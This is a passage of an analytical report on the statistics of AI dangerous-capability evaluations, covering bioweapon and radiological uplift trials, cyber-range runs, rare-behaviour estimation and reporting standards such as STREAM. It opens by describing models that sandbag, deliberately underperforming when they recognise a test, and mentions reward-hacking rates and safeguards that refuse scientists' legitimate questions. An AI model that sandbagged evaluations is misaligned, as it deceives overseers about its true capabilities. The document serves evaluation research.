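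These methods assume that the model is trying to succeed. A model might deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", if it recognises that it is being tested. Fine-tuning the model on examples of the task may recover the hidden ability. However, Barnett and Thiergart note that this works only where people can supply good examples. Fine-tuning would not reveal an attack method that no human knows.

Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with earlier models and had a new model write the next response. They then asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations and 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real use. A model that can recognise a test when asked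 doesn't necessarily underperform in one, but a claim that a capability is absent is stronger if the model had little chance of telling the test from real use.

### Estimating rare behaviours from small tests

Some harms matter even at rates far too low for direct testing to detect. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations will occur about a thousand times a day in a service that handles a billion conversations a day. Kaur calculates that, for any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials in which the behaviour never appears would favour half that rate over the rate itself by less than 2 to 1. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how often rare behaviours occur without waiting for them to happen.

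Some of this rarity comes from chance in the model's answers to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. An automated judge scored the answers, and with so many per request, wrongly marking one in 10,000 as harmful could account for much of the 74%.

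To avoid sampling thousands of answers, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often. They then corrected for the alteration with importance sampling, in which each harmful answer counts in proportion to how probable it is under the original model relative to the unsafe one:

estimated rate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × P(answer, original model) / P(answer, unsafe model)]

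Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times as probable under that version as under the original. The estimated rate for the original is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method estimated rates of about this size with 500 samples, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to match its results. It requires access to the model's internals, and it can miss a type of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives. Each estimate also applies only to the prompt tested, since harmless-looking rewording sometimes changed the rate by several orders of magnitude.

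*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts how the risk from the worst prompt grows with the number of prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues measured the probability p that each test prompt would produce the behaviour, even if the model had never shown it during the test. They converted each p into a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts.

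Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour (p = 10⁻⁶) and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (p = 10⁻⁴). Using ten times as many prompts multiplied the size of the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent shrinks to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst prompt in 100,000 would have a chance of about 1.7%.

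When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are in the test, and they assume future prompts will come from the same source. Ten agent runs that each end in success or failure don't provide the small probabilities the method needs.

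A graded measure of severity makes another approach possible. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Its method finds the prompts with the most severe results, generates similar prompts that are at least as severe, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If 10% of prompts pass the first threshold, 10% of those pass the second and 10% of those pass the third, the overall rate is 0.1%. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. In an agent evaluation, the number of steps completed in an attack might serve as the graded measure, but only if progress through the early steps leads towards full success.

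Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts from random numbers, using another model's vocabulary, and the estimated rates changed when they used a different model's vocabulary. They therefore describe the results as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in real use. The same caution applies to any estimate of how often a rare behaviour occurs, because a rate has no meaning without the set of prompts it refers to.

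The simulated conversations of Williams and colleagues come closer to real use, and their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later observed. However, they predicted a calculator hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which more samples would not have corrected. For still rarer failures, they suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance afterwards. That could help with a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, but not with one that depends on a new tool or ability that the old conversations never required.

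## Claiming that a dangerous capability is present or has grown

An evaluator who says that a dangerous capability is present may mean that the model has done the task once, that its success rate is above a threshold, or that it does better than a baseline, such as an older model or people working without the model. One genuine success is enough to establish the first claim. The second needs enough trials to distinguish the success rate from the threshold. The third usually needs the most trials, because the evaluator has to estimate two success rates and chance affects both.

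An observed success rate above the threshold is not enough to claim that a capability is present. Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models on a programming task in which the agent removes near-duplicate lines from a file, with a threshold success rate of 20%. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, and the system card, Anthropic's published safety report, puts both above the threshold. Calculated from those counts, the exact one-sided p-value against 20% is 0.03 for Opus 4 and 0.21 for Sonnet 4, so Sonnet 4's true rate could easily be below 20%. Anthropic had designed the test to show that models were below the threshold, and it was still right to conclude that the test could no longer do that.

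Anthropic calls such tests "rule-out" evaluations and distinguishes them from "rule-in" evaluations, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold and have a higher bar. On two long virology tasks, it treated a score below 50% as ruling the capability out, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and anything in between as a reason for more testing. Small evaluations often produce scores in that middle range, and planning for this removes the pressure to declare the capability present or absent.

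### An uplift trial with eight people per group

Suppose eight people try to complete a dangerous planning task with only the internet, and eight others try with the internet and a model. Two succeed without the model and five with it. The success rate is 2.5 times as high with the model, which sounds alarming.

The usual test for two small groups is Fisher's exact test. The evaluator takes the seven successes as given and calculates how often chance alone would put at least five of them in the group with the model. There are C(16, 7) = 11,440 ways to pick seven people out of 16, so:

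p = [C(8,5) × C(8,2) + C(8,6) × C(8,1) + C(8,7) × C(8,0)] / C(16,7) = (1,568 + 224 + 8) / 11,440 = 0.157

If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about one time in six.

For the maximum likelihood ratio, the evaluator compares the best-fitting separate rates, 25% and 62.5%, with the best-fitting shared rate, 7/16 or 43.75%:

(0.25² × 0.75⁶ × 0.625⁵ × 0.375³) / (0.4375⁷ × 0.5625⁹) = 3.2

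This is the ceiling on the evidence against that shared rate.

The Bayes factor needs a prior for each hypothesis. If the two rates differ and each has a uniform prior, every count from zero to eight is equally probable in each group, so this result has a probability of 1/9 × 1/9, or 0.0123. If the groups share one rate with a uniform prior, a total of seven successes has a probability of 1/17 and this split of the seven has a probability of 1,568/11,440, so the result has a probability of 1/17 × 1,568/11,440, or 0.0081. The Bayes factor is 0.0123/0.0081, or 1.5. Allowing only differences in the model's favour raises it to 2.8.

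The evidence is weak by every measure, but it doesn't show that the model is harmless. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.7 to 9.3, so given these data, the model could slightly hinder people or make them about nine times as likely to succeed.

If the true rates are 25% and 62.5%, a trial with eight people per group will give a significant result at the one-sided 5% level only 23% of the time. The table shows roughly how many people each group needs, using the standard approximation for Fisher's test.

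| Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 26 | 34 |
| 25% | 50% | 53 | 70 |
| 25% | 40% | 133 | 178 |
| 5% | 10% | 381 | 513 |

The last row is discouraging because dangerous tasks are hard. Few people succeed with or without help, so even a doubling of the success rate is very difficult to detect.

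### OpenAI's 2024 study and its significance threshold

An early dispute over an uplift trial was mostly about which statistical test to use. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone attempted five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a 10-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students.

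OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift". It had tested each combination of measure, task and group separately and applied the Bonferroni correction. If the correction covered all 50 combinations, a difference needed a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant. OpenAI added in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy, which needs no correction, would have been significant.

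Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the correction needless. He argued that it guards against searching many outcomes for one that looks significant by chance, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the use of the correction as the main objection to the study, because without it the chatbot would have counted as a potential aid.

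Marcus is right that the important question was whether GPT-4 helps at all, whereas a correction for 50 tests is suitable for identifying the particular tasks on which it helps. However, the single test is fully convincing only if the researchers chose it before seeing the results, and Marcus himself asked for a larger study with one preregistered test. His other argument is weaker. The experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which he compared to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if chance had put the more capable experts in the GPT-4 group, all five results would have tended to favor GPT-4.

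Marcus also pointed to the task of formulating a pathogen. On that task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with 1 of 25 without it. The rate was four times as high with GPT-4, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.17, about the same as in the invented trial.

The data do not support the words "at most". OpenAI acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects, and it gave no upper confidence limit for the uplift.

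### Anthropic's acquisition trial for Claude 4

In Anthropic's trial with groups of 8 to 10 people, participants drafted a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Before deciding on safeguards, Anthropic judged that a score five times the control group's would mean significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Average scores were 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% for the group with Claude Opus 4, and 42% ± 11% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4. The ratios to the control group's score were 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

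Both ratios are below 2.8. Anthropic still said that the result for Opus 4 was too close to rule out the need for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not reach that level.

How well the data support these conclusions depends on what the ± figures mean. The table gives rough 95% intervals for the two ratios, recalculated from the published averages for nine people per group.

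| If the ± figure is | Opus 4 ratio | Sonnet 4 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A standard deviation between participants | 1.8 to 3.7 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| A standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

An undefined ± sign can leave readers unable to check a decision that depends on it. Caution about Opus 4 is justified on every reading of the sign, because the interval extends beyond 2.8 each time. Clearing Sonnet 4 is justified on the first reading but not on the last, which leaves even a fivefold uplift possible. Anthropic also had other evidence about Sonnet 4, including expert red-teaming, but said the trial used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the final version.

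Graded scores gave this trial much more information than a pass/fail result would have. All participants made critical errors in their plans, so a count of fully workable plans would have been zero in every group.

### The large trials of 2026

Even with 153 participants, the eight-week laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had an inconclusive main result. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The primary outcome was completing three tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them.

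The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With the low rates they observed, they estimated that the study had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. Their 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

With uniform priors on both success rates, the counts favour equal rates by about 10 to 1. This ratio overstates the evidence that the models made no difference, because those priors put most of their weight on large differences between the groups that nobody would expect on such a hard task. Against the specific hypothesis that models double the success rate, the counts favour equal rates by only 2.6 to 1, even when each hypothesis is given its best-fitting baseline.

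People with models tended to do better on other outcomes. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025), although excluding people after randomisation can unbalance the groups. In a Bayesian analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

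The researchers concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. "Modest benefit" is a fair summary, but the claim of no substantial increase is safe only if a doubling wouldn't count as substantial. The researchers partly concede this by describing the trial as underpowered.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a far larger effect for work on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval's lower limit is just above the upper limit of the pooled laboratory estimate. The two results are compatible because answering questions about biology is different from growing cells. The study was also small, with ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds doing the written and multiple-choice tasks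 and 47 with scientific training doing the coding and agentic ones.

Amazon's study was larger than either, and its rule for declaring uplift was much stricter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes 527 non-experts who wrote attack plans in the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) domain. In each domain, one group used a pre-release model from the start, one used only a search engine, and one planned with a search engine, then revised the plan with the model on a second day. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

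Uplift counted as material if the model improved both new and revised plans on at least one measure. Each improvement had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then added safety training and updated its content filters, and a retest with the same criteria no longer showed uplift.

The radiological finding is convincing because it passed a demanding test, but some of the improvement in revised plans may have come from the extra day, since nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. The negative findings are harder to interpret. If the model's true effect on a measure is exactly 10% of the scale, the estimate will fall short of 10% about half the time in each of the two comparisons, so the rule will usually miss an effect that Gupta and colleagues define as material, unless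 it shows up on several measures. The results in the other three domains therefore support "no confirmed uplift" but not "no uplift". The retest has the same limitation, because a rule that makes uplift hard to declare also makes it easy to clear a mitigated model.

### Twenty people and no control group

Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models (models anyone can download), describes a trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Ten novices used an early version of its Beam model, and ten others used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, and a specialist graded the plans. One person with Beam and two with Kimi scored above zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

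Reflection AI noted the small sample and the outlier, and said it could therefore conclude only that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". That conclusion doesn't follow, because uplift is a comparison with people who have no model, and the trial had no such group. If ten people with only the internet had all scored zero, the Kimi user who scored 56 might have been the kind of success the trial was meant to detect.

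The sample size also counts against the conclusion. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, so the upper bound on the proportion of Beam users who would do so is 39%. Two of the ten Kimi users did, which gives an upper bound of 51%. The comparison between the models is just as uncertain, with a p-value of 0.5. The trial supports a narrower claim, that most novices scored zero after five hours with either model.

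Reflection AI has some justification for comparing Beam with an existing model, because it judges whether a release adds risk beyond what other open-weight models already pose. The trial was one of several inputs to that judgment. But the trial provides only weak evidence that Beam adds little to Kimi's risk, and even strong evidence of that would not show whether Kimi's own contribution to risk is small.

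### Ten runs on a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated network on which evaluators let agents practise attacks. The three successes in example A come from a range that AISI calls The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April, was the first model to complete it, so Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, had failed all ten of its attempts. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.11 for the difference between the two models, whereas testing the same three successes against a fixed threshold of 5% gave 0.0115. The evidence for a difference between the models is weaker because ten failures leave Opus 4.6's success rate uncertain.

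"First model to complete the range" accurately describes the attempts, but it can mislead readers about what the older models can do. AISI gave several of them only five runs at the full budget of 100 million tokens. A model with a 30% success rate would fail all five runs 17% of the time.

AISI also published the average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. Step counts can show a difference between models that completion counts do not. If each model's step counts had a standard deviation of about five, a gap of six steps with ten runs each would be 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. Readers need all ten step counts for each model to check that assumption.

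AISI concluded from the three completions that Mythos Preview is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it has access. This is a claim that a capability is present, and it follows from the completions. AISI declined to extend the conclusion to well-defended systems, because its range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

By May the figure for The Last Ones had risen to 6 of 10, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. TokenFeed attributes the two figures to different versions of the model. The rate doubled from 3 of 10, but the p-value for the increase is 0.18, and two sets of ten runs from an unchanged model would often differ by as much. The first completions of Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no model had solved before, are more informative because they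 establish that the model can solve it.

The table puts the pass/fail comparisons on one scale, and every p-value is one-sided. The researchers published the two laboratory p-values, and all other measures are recalculated from the counts. A Bayes factor below 1 favours equal rates.

| Comparison | Counts | P-value | Maximum likelihood ratio | Bayes factor, uniform priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented uplift trial | 5 of 8, 2 of 8 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
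| OpenAI, experts scoring 8 or more on formulation | 4 of 25, 1 of 25 | 0.17 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Laboratory trial, primary outcome | 4 of 77, 5 of 76 | 0.76 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Laboratory trial, cell culture | 53 of 77, 42 of 76 | 0.059 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 and Beam, scores above zero | 2 of 10, 1 of 10 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | 3 of 10, 0 of 10 | 0.11 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Mythos Preview, May and April | 6 of 10, 3 of 10 | 0.18 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

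None of these comparisons is significant at the 5% level, and no Bayes factor is above 2. Several of the developers' and evaluators' statements are still sound, because they are based on a single success, graded scores or a decision to be cautious.

### What a strict threshold costs

Researchers adopted strict significance thresholds mainly to keep false discoveries out of the scientific literature. In a safety test, a false positive means unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release, while a false negative means releasing a dangerous model without protection. OpenAI wrote about its own study that false negatives may be far worse than false positives in evaluations of model risk.

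In the invented trial, Fisher's test guards against false alarms much better than against misses. With eight people per group and a 5% significance level, it raises a false alarm only 1.3% of the time if the success rate is 25% in both groups. If the model raises the rate to 62.5%, the test misses the increase 77% of the time. A looser rule, equivalent to a significance level of about 20%, would raise the alarm whenever at least three more people succeed with the model than without it. False alarms would then rise to 7% and misses fall to 38%.

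The better rule depends on the losses and the prior odds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model raises the rate to 62.5% and a 90% chance that it has no effect. As before, safeguards add a loss of 1 unit and prevent the harm entirely. The table shows the average loss under four policies.

| Policy | Average loss if a miss costs 5 | Average loss if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Never add safeguards | 0.50 | 5.00 |
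| Add them if p is 0.05 or less | 0.42 | 3.86 |
| Add them if three more people succeed with the model | 0.32 | 2.03 |
| Always add safeguards | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the loss from a miss is 5 units, the looser rule is best. If it is 50, both rules are worse than adding safeguards whatever the trial shows, because a trial this small is too likely to miss the danger. The strict rule beats the looser one only if the loss from a miss is less than about 2.4 times the loss from adding safeguards.

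### Should developers act on weak evidence?

Anthropic later explained that it had activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift.

Strong evidence can arrive too late, which is one reason to act early. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published lessons from one of the laboratory trial's organisers. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Safeguards can also take months to develop, so a company that starts work on them only after a significant result may have a dangerous model in public use before they are ready.

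Developers can partly reverse a mistake with a model they host by tightening its safeguards, but they can't recall a model once they release its weights. The same weak evidence is therefore a stronger reason to withhold Beam's weights than to restrict a hosted model.

Weak evidence is often wrong, though, and safeguards also harm some people, such as the scientists METR mentions, whose legitimate questions a model refuses to answer. False alarms also add up over many tests, and people who hear many of them may stop responding to real ones. If a developer ran 20 trials like the invented one on harmless models, the looser rule would raise at least one false alarm about 78% of the time, compared with 22% for the strict rule.

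Sceptics can also point to the laboratory trial. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks, against 12% without, and several of them lowered their estimates of the risk because of the result. Benchmark scores had made the danger from novices using models for laboratory work look more certain than it was. A policy of acting on any inconclusive result would also make safeguards depend on the size of the trial instead of the danger of the model, since a small enough trial is always inconclusive.

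These objections apply to treating weak evidence as a finding, and to expensive measures that are hard to undo. They apply much less to preparation. METR separates when to start building safeguards from when they must work reliably, and the two can have different standards of evidence. Five successes against two is enough reason to start building safeguards and to fund a larger trial. Whether to switch the safeguards on before that trial ends depends on how much harm a miss would do compared with the safeguards. If it would do 50 times as much, the developer should switch them on.

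## Existing reporting rules and how far developers follow them

Readers can't check Anthropic's decision to clear Claude Sonnet 4 because the company doesn't state what the ± sign in the model's trial results means. Several organisations have published rules or recommendations that would prevent this kind of omission. Most of them cover the figures used in a statistical argument, such as the number of test questions and the uncertainty of a score. They give less guidance on how to conclude from those figures that a capability is present or absent.

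### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how model reports, also called system cards, should describe benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Twenty-three experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on drafts. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. The information has to be in the report itself, so a sample size that appears only in a separate paper about the benchmark earns nothing.

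Three of the criteria supply most of what a reader needs to judge the strength of a result.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling a capability in or out | Whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges that would indicate presence or absence, a brief justification, and whether the developer set them before or after testing |
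| Number of items | The number of different questions, or a measure of task size, such as subtasks, for agents | If the developer used only part of a longer test, the original length and how it chose the part |
| Uncertainty | A suitable measure, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level | The number of evaluation runs as well, with the uncertainty in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph |

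The uncertainty criterion is weakest for results that developers cite to show that a model lacks a capability. When a model fails all ten runs, the usual standard error is zero, so a report could earn the point by printing "0% ± 0%" and stating the number of runs, even though the upper bound on the model's success rate is 26%. A strict assessor might refuse the point because the uncertainty measure has to be "appropriate", but McCaslin and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the evaluator by default.

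The criterion also lets a developer earn full credit for an interval that shows only how much the score would vary if the model answered the same questions again, without also reporting a wider one that covers uncertainty about the choice of questions. In the sample text that McCaslin and colleagues offer developers as a guide, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs of a whole benchmark, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Another sample gives the same average a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the variation between runs, dividing it by √10 and multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.1 points, almost exactly half the width of the interval. The interval therefore seems to leave out the uncertainty about whether similar questions would have given a different score. Including that uncertainty made the interval eight times as wide in the benchmark of optical design tasks.

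The score ranges for ruling a capability in or out have a related weakness, because they apply to the observed score and not to the unknown success rate. In another sample text, a developer preregisters that a score below 60%, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. If the model gets 29 of 50 questions right (58%), it meets this criterion, but the one-sided upper bound on its success rate is about 70%. A model with a true rate of exactly 60% would score below 60% on this test 44% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would do so 19% of the time. The upper bound is below 60% only if the model gets at most 23 of the 50 questions right (46%).

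The sample text partly addresses this. Its imaginary developer argues that the test is much easier than real laboratory work, so even a model somewhat above 60% might be of little use to an attacker. The safety margin then comes from the choice of task instead of the statistics. This is reasonable if the developer has evidence that the task is easier, and that evidence belongs in the justification that STREAM requires.

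A criterion on elicitation also requires developers to describe how they sampled the model's answers. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt and the evaluator keeps the best of five answers, the model will score about 67%. A reader who doesn't know about the five attempts could mistake that for the success rate per attempt.

STREAM's criteria also include whether a report gives "falsification" conditions for its overall conclusions, which are results that would show them to be wrong, and whether the developer preregistered these conditions. For the absence claim in example B, a developer could announce before testing that it would withdraw the claim after three or more successes in 61 runs. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* similarly calls for companies to explain what would change their minds, and says this should be easy.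 Writing down a condition is easy, but a developer can't choose the number of successes sensibly without first choosing a threshold rate and a number of runs. Few developers have published these.

McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations or conclusions are badly flawed, provided it discloses enough for outsiders to notice the flaws. The disclosures in Reflection AI's report on its Beam model, for example, let readers see that the trial could not support the report's conclusion about uplift.

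Developers may omit dangerous details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for the relevant point in the report. This exemption is sensible for test questions about pathogens, but it rarely justifies leaving out counts such as "3 of 10", because an attacker learns very little from them.

### Guidance from governments and from Anthropic

Government guidance concentrates on how to run an evaluation. The main US document is NIST AI 800-2; NIST also published the paper on statistical models, NIST AI 800-3. In July 2026, evaluation bodies from nine countries and the European Union built on NIST AI 800-2 in *Best Practice*, a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It links to the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2. The network took three principles for designing a test from NIST: results should be comparable across models, conditions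 should resemble real use, and the number of items and trials should balance statistical power against cost.

The International Network asks evaluators to report a standard error, a confidence interval or its Bayesian equivalent, a credible interval. It also recommends several trials per item and, where possible, a power analysis to choose the number of items. For risk assessments, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of average accuracy. The glossary in its guidance calls preregistration best practice and defines it strictly, as documenting, reviewing and approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before starting to set up the model for testing. The step-by-step instructions omit preregistration but tell evaluators to specify in advance what they are evaluating for.

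One of the recommendations is hard to follow with few tasks. The network suggests tuning prompts on 70% to 80% of the items and reserving the other 20% to 30% for the reported result, so that the search for good prompts doesn't inflate the final score. With ten tasks, only two or three would be left for the reported result. If the model failed all three, the upper bound on its success rate would be 63%. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more, so an evaluator with ten tasks could reasonably tune on fewer than seven.

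The network tells evaluators to attach an interval to a score. It leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so it does not say whether they can claim absence when the interval is 0% to 31%.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets broader requirements. By the network's account, Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In their usual senses, these mean that the result reflects the model's behaviour rather than a fault in the test, that it holds in conditions outside the test, and that others can obtain it again. An evaluation lacks internal validity if the agent fails because its commands never reach the computer network. AISI's simulated networks without active defenders raise doubts about external validity. A test can meet all three requirements and still have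 too few runs to give a precise result.

Developers have started to publish their own advice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends how to design, run and report safety evaluations, which it distinguishes from tests of specific capabilities. A safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, for instance by giving instructions for self-harm or wrong information about a drug dose. The same statistics apply, with a harmful answer counted as a success.

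Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. If the old model gives harmful answers to 3 of 100 requests and the new one to 1 of 100, the new model has scored better, but Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.31, so calling it "safer" would be a guess.

### An audit of three model reports

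In 2025 the major developers' reports omitted much of what STREAM asks for. For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, published between April and June 2025. For most evaluations, two of the researchers independently compared the text with each STREAM criterion. All three then discussed the judgements, settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

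| Model report | Evaluation | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Best-documented evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-documented evaluation | 5 of 19 |

The denominators differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. Reed and colleagues scored each criterion by the best example in any of the three reports. By that measure, developers had met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including 8 fully. No report met the other seven. None gave an example benchmark question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions about the model's capabilities.

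The missing falsification conditions are a more serious gap than the count suggests. Anthropic's report gave scores that would rule a capability in or out on two virology tasks, but a developer's overall conclusion usually rests on many tests. If one result is alarming and five are reassuring, and the developer hasn't said what would change its overall conclusion, readers can't tell whether any result on the alarming test would have done so.

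Confidence intervals were almost as rare. All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model helps with problems in laboratory work. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for this test, but it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two reports included. No report gave both the experts' scores and the uncertainty, and a reader needs both to judge whether a model outperforms experts.

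Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the Gemini results. The model outperformed the experts on three of six tests, and the difference was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This is much more worrying than the original comparison with earlier Gemini models. The comparison with experts is imperfect because they took a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to identify every correct option while the model had to choose only one.

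The choice of test version also affected OpenAI's results. On the easier version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 had made no progress. When the test's designers ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Confidence intervals around the two 59% scores could not have revealed this difference, because the problem was the easier version's apparent ceiling, not its sample size. Batalis gives a simpler example of how format changes what a test measures, which is that naming the capital of Laos unaided is harder than picking it from a list of four cities. Random guessing on four-option questions is correct a quarter of the time, so a threshold for them has to be well above 25%.

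Another case was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons in the Claude 4 report. Reed and colleagues objected that without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall, planning or something else. The number of questions is one of the most useful and easiest figures to publish, because readers can use it with the score to calculate an interval even when the developer prints none. A score of 50% on 33 questions, for example, has a Wilson interval of about 34% to 66%.

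Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped to write STREAM, so in their audit they judged the reports by their own standard. The developers could not have followed it because it came out after their reports. The companies they chose were already among the most open, so the average report from that period was probably worse. They also left out uplift trials and red-teaming, which STREAM does not yet fully cover, so they did not grade Anthropic's trial with 8 to 10 people per group, where the meaning of the ± sign mattered most.

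### Explicit claims and outside reviewers in 2026

Some later publications come closer to following STREAM. A research paper on forecasting includes OpenAI's preregistered claim that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate. This is the kind of falsifiable conclusion that Reed and colleagues could not find in 2025. Anthropic published the threshold it used to judge a virology score for Claude Mythos 5.1, so readers could see how close the score was to the threshold.

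Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into numbered claims. One is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. Anthropic supports this with separate arguments from its experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models the claim covers, and its tests of them.

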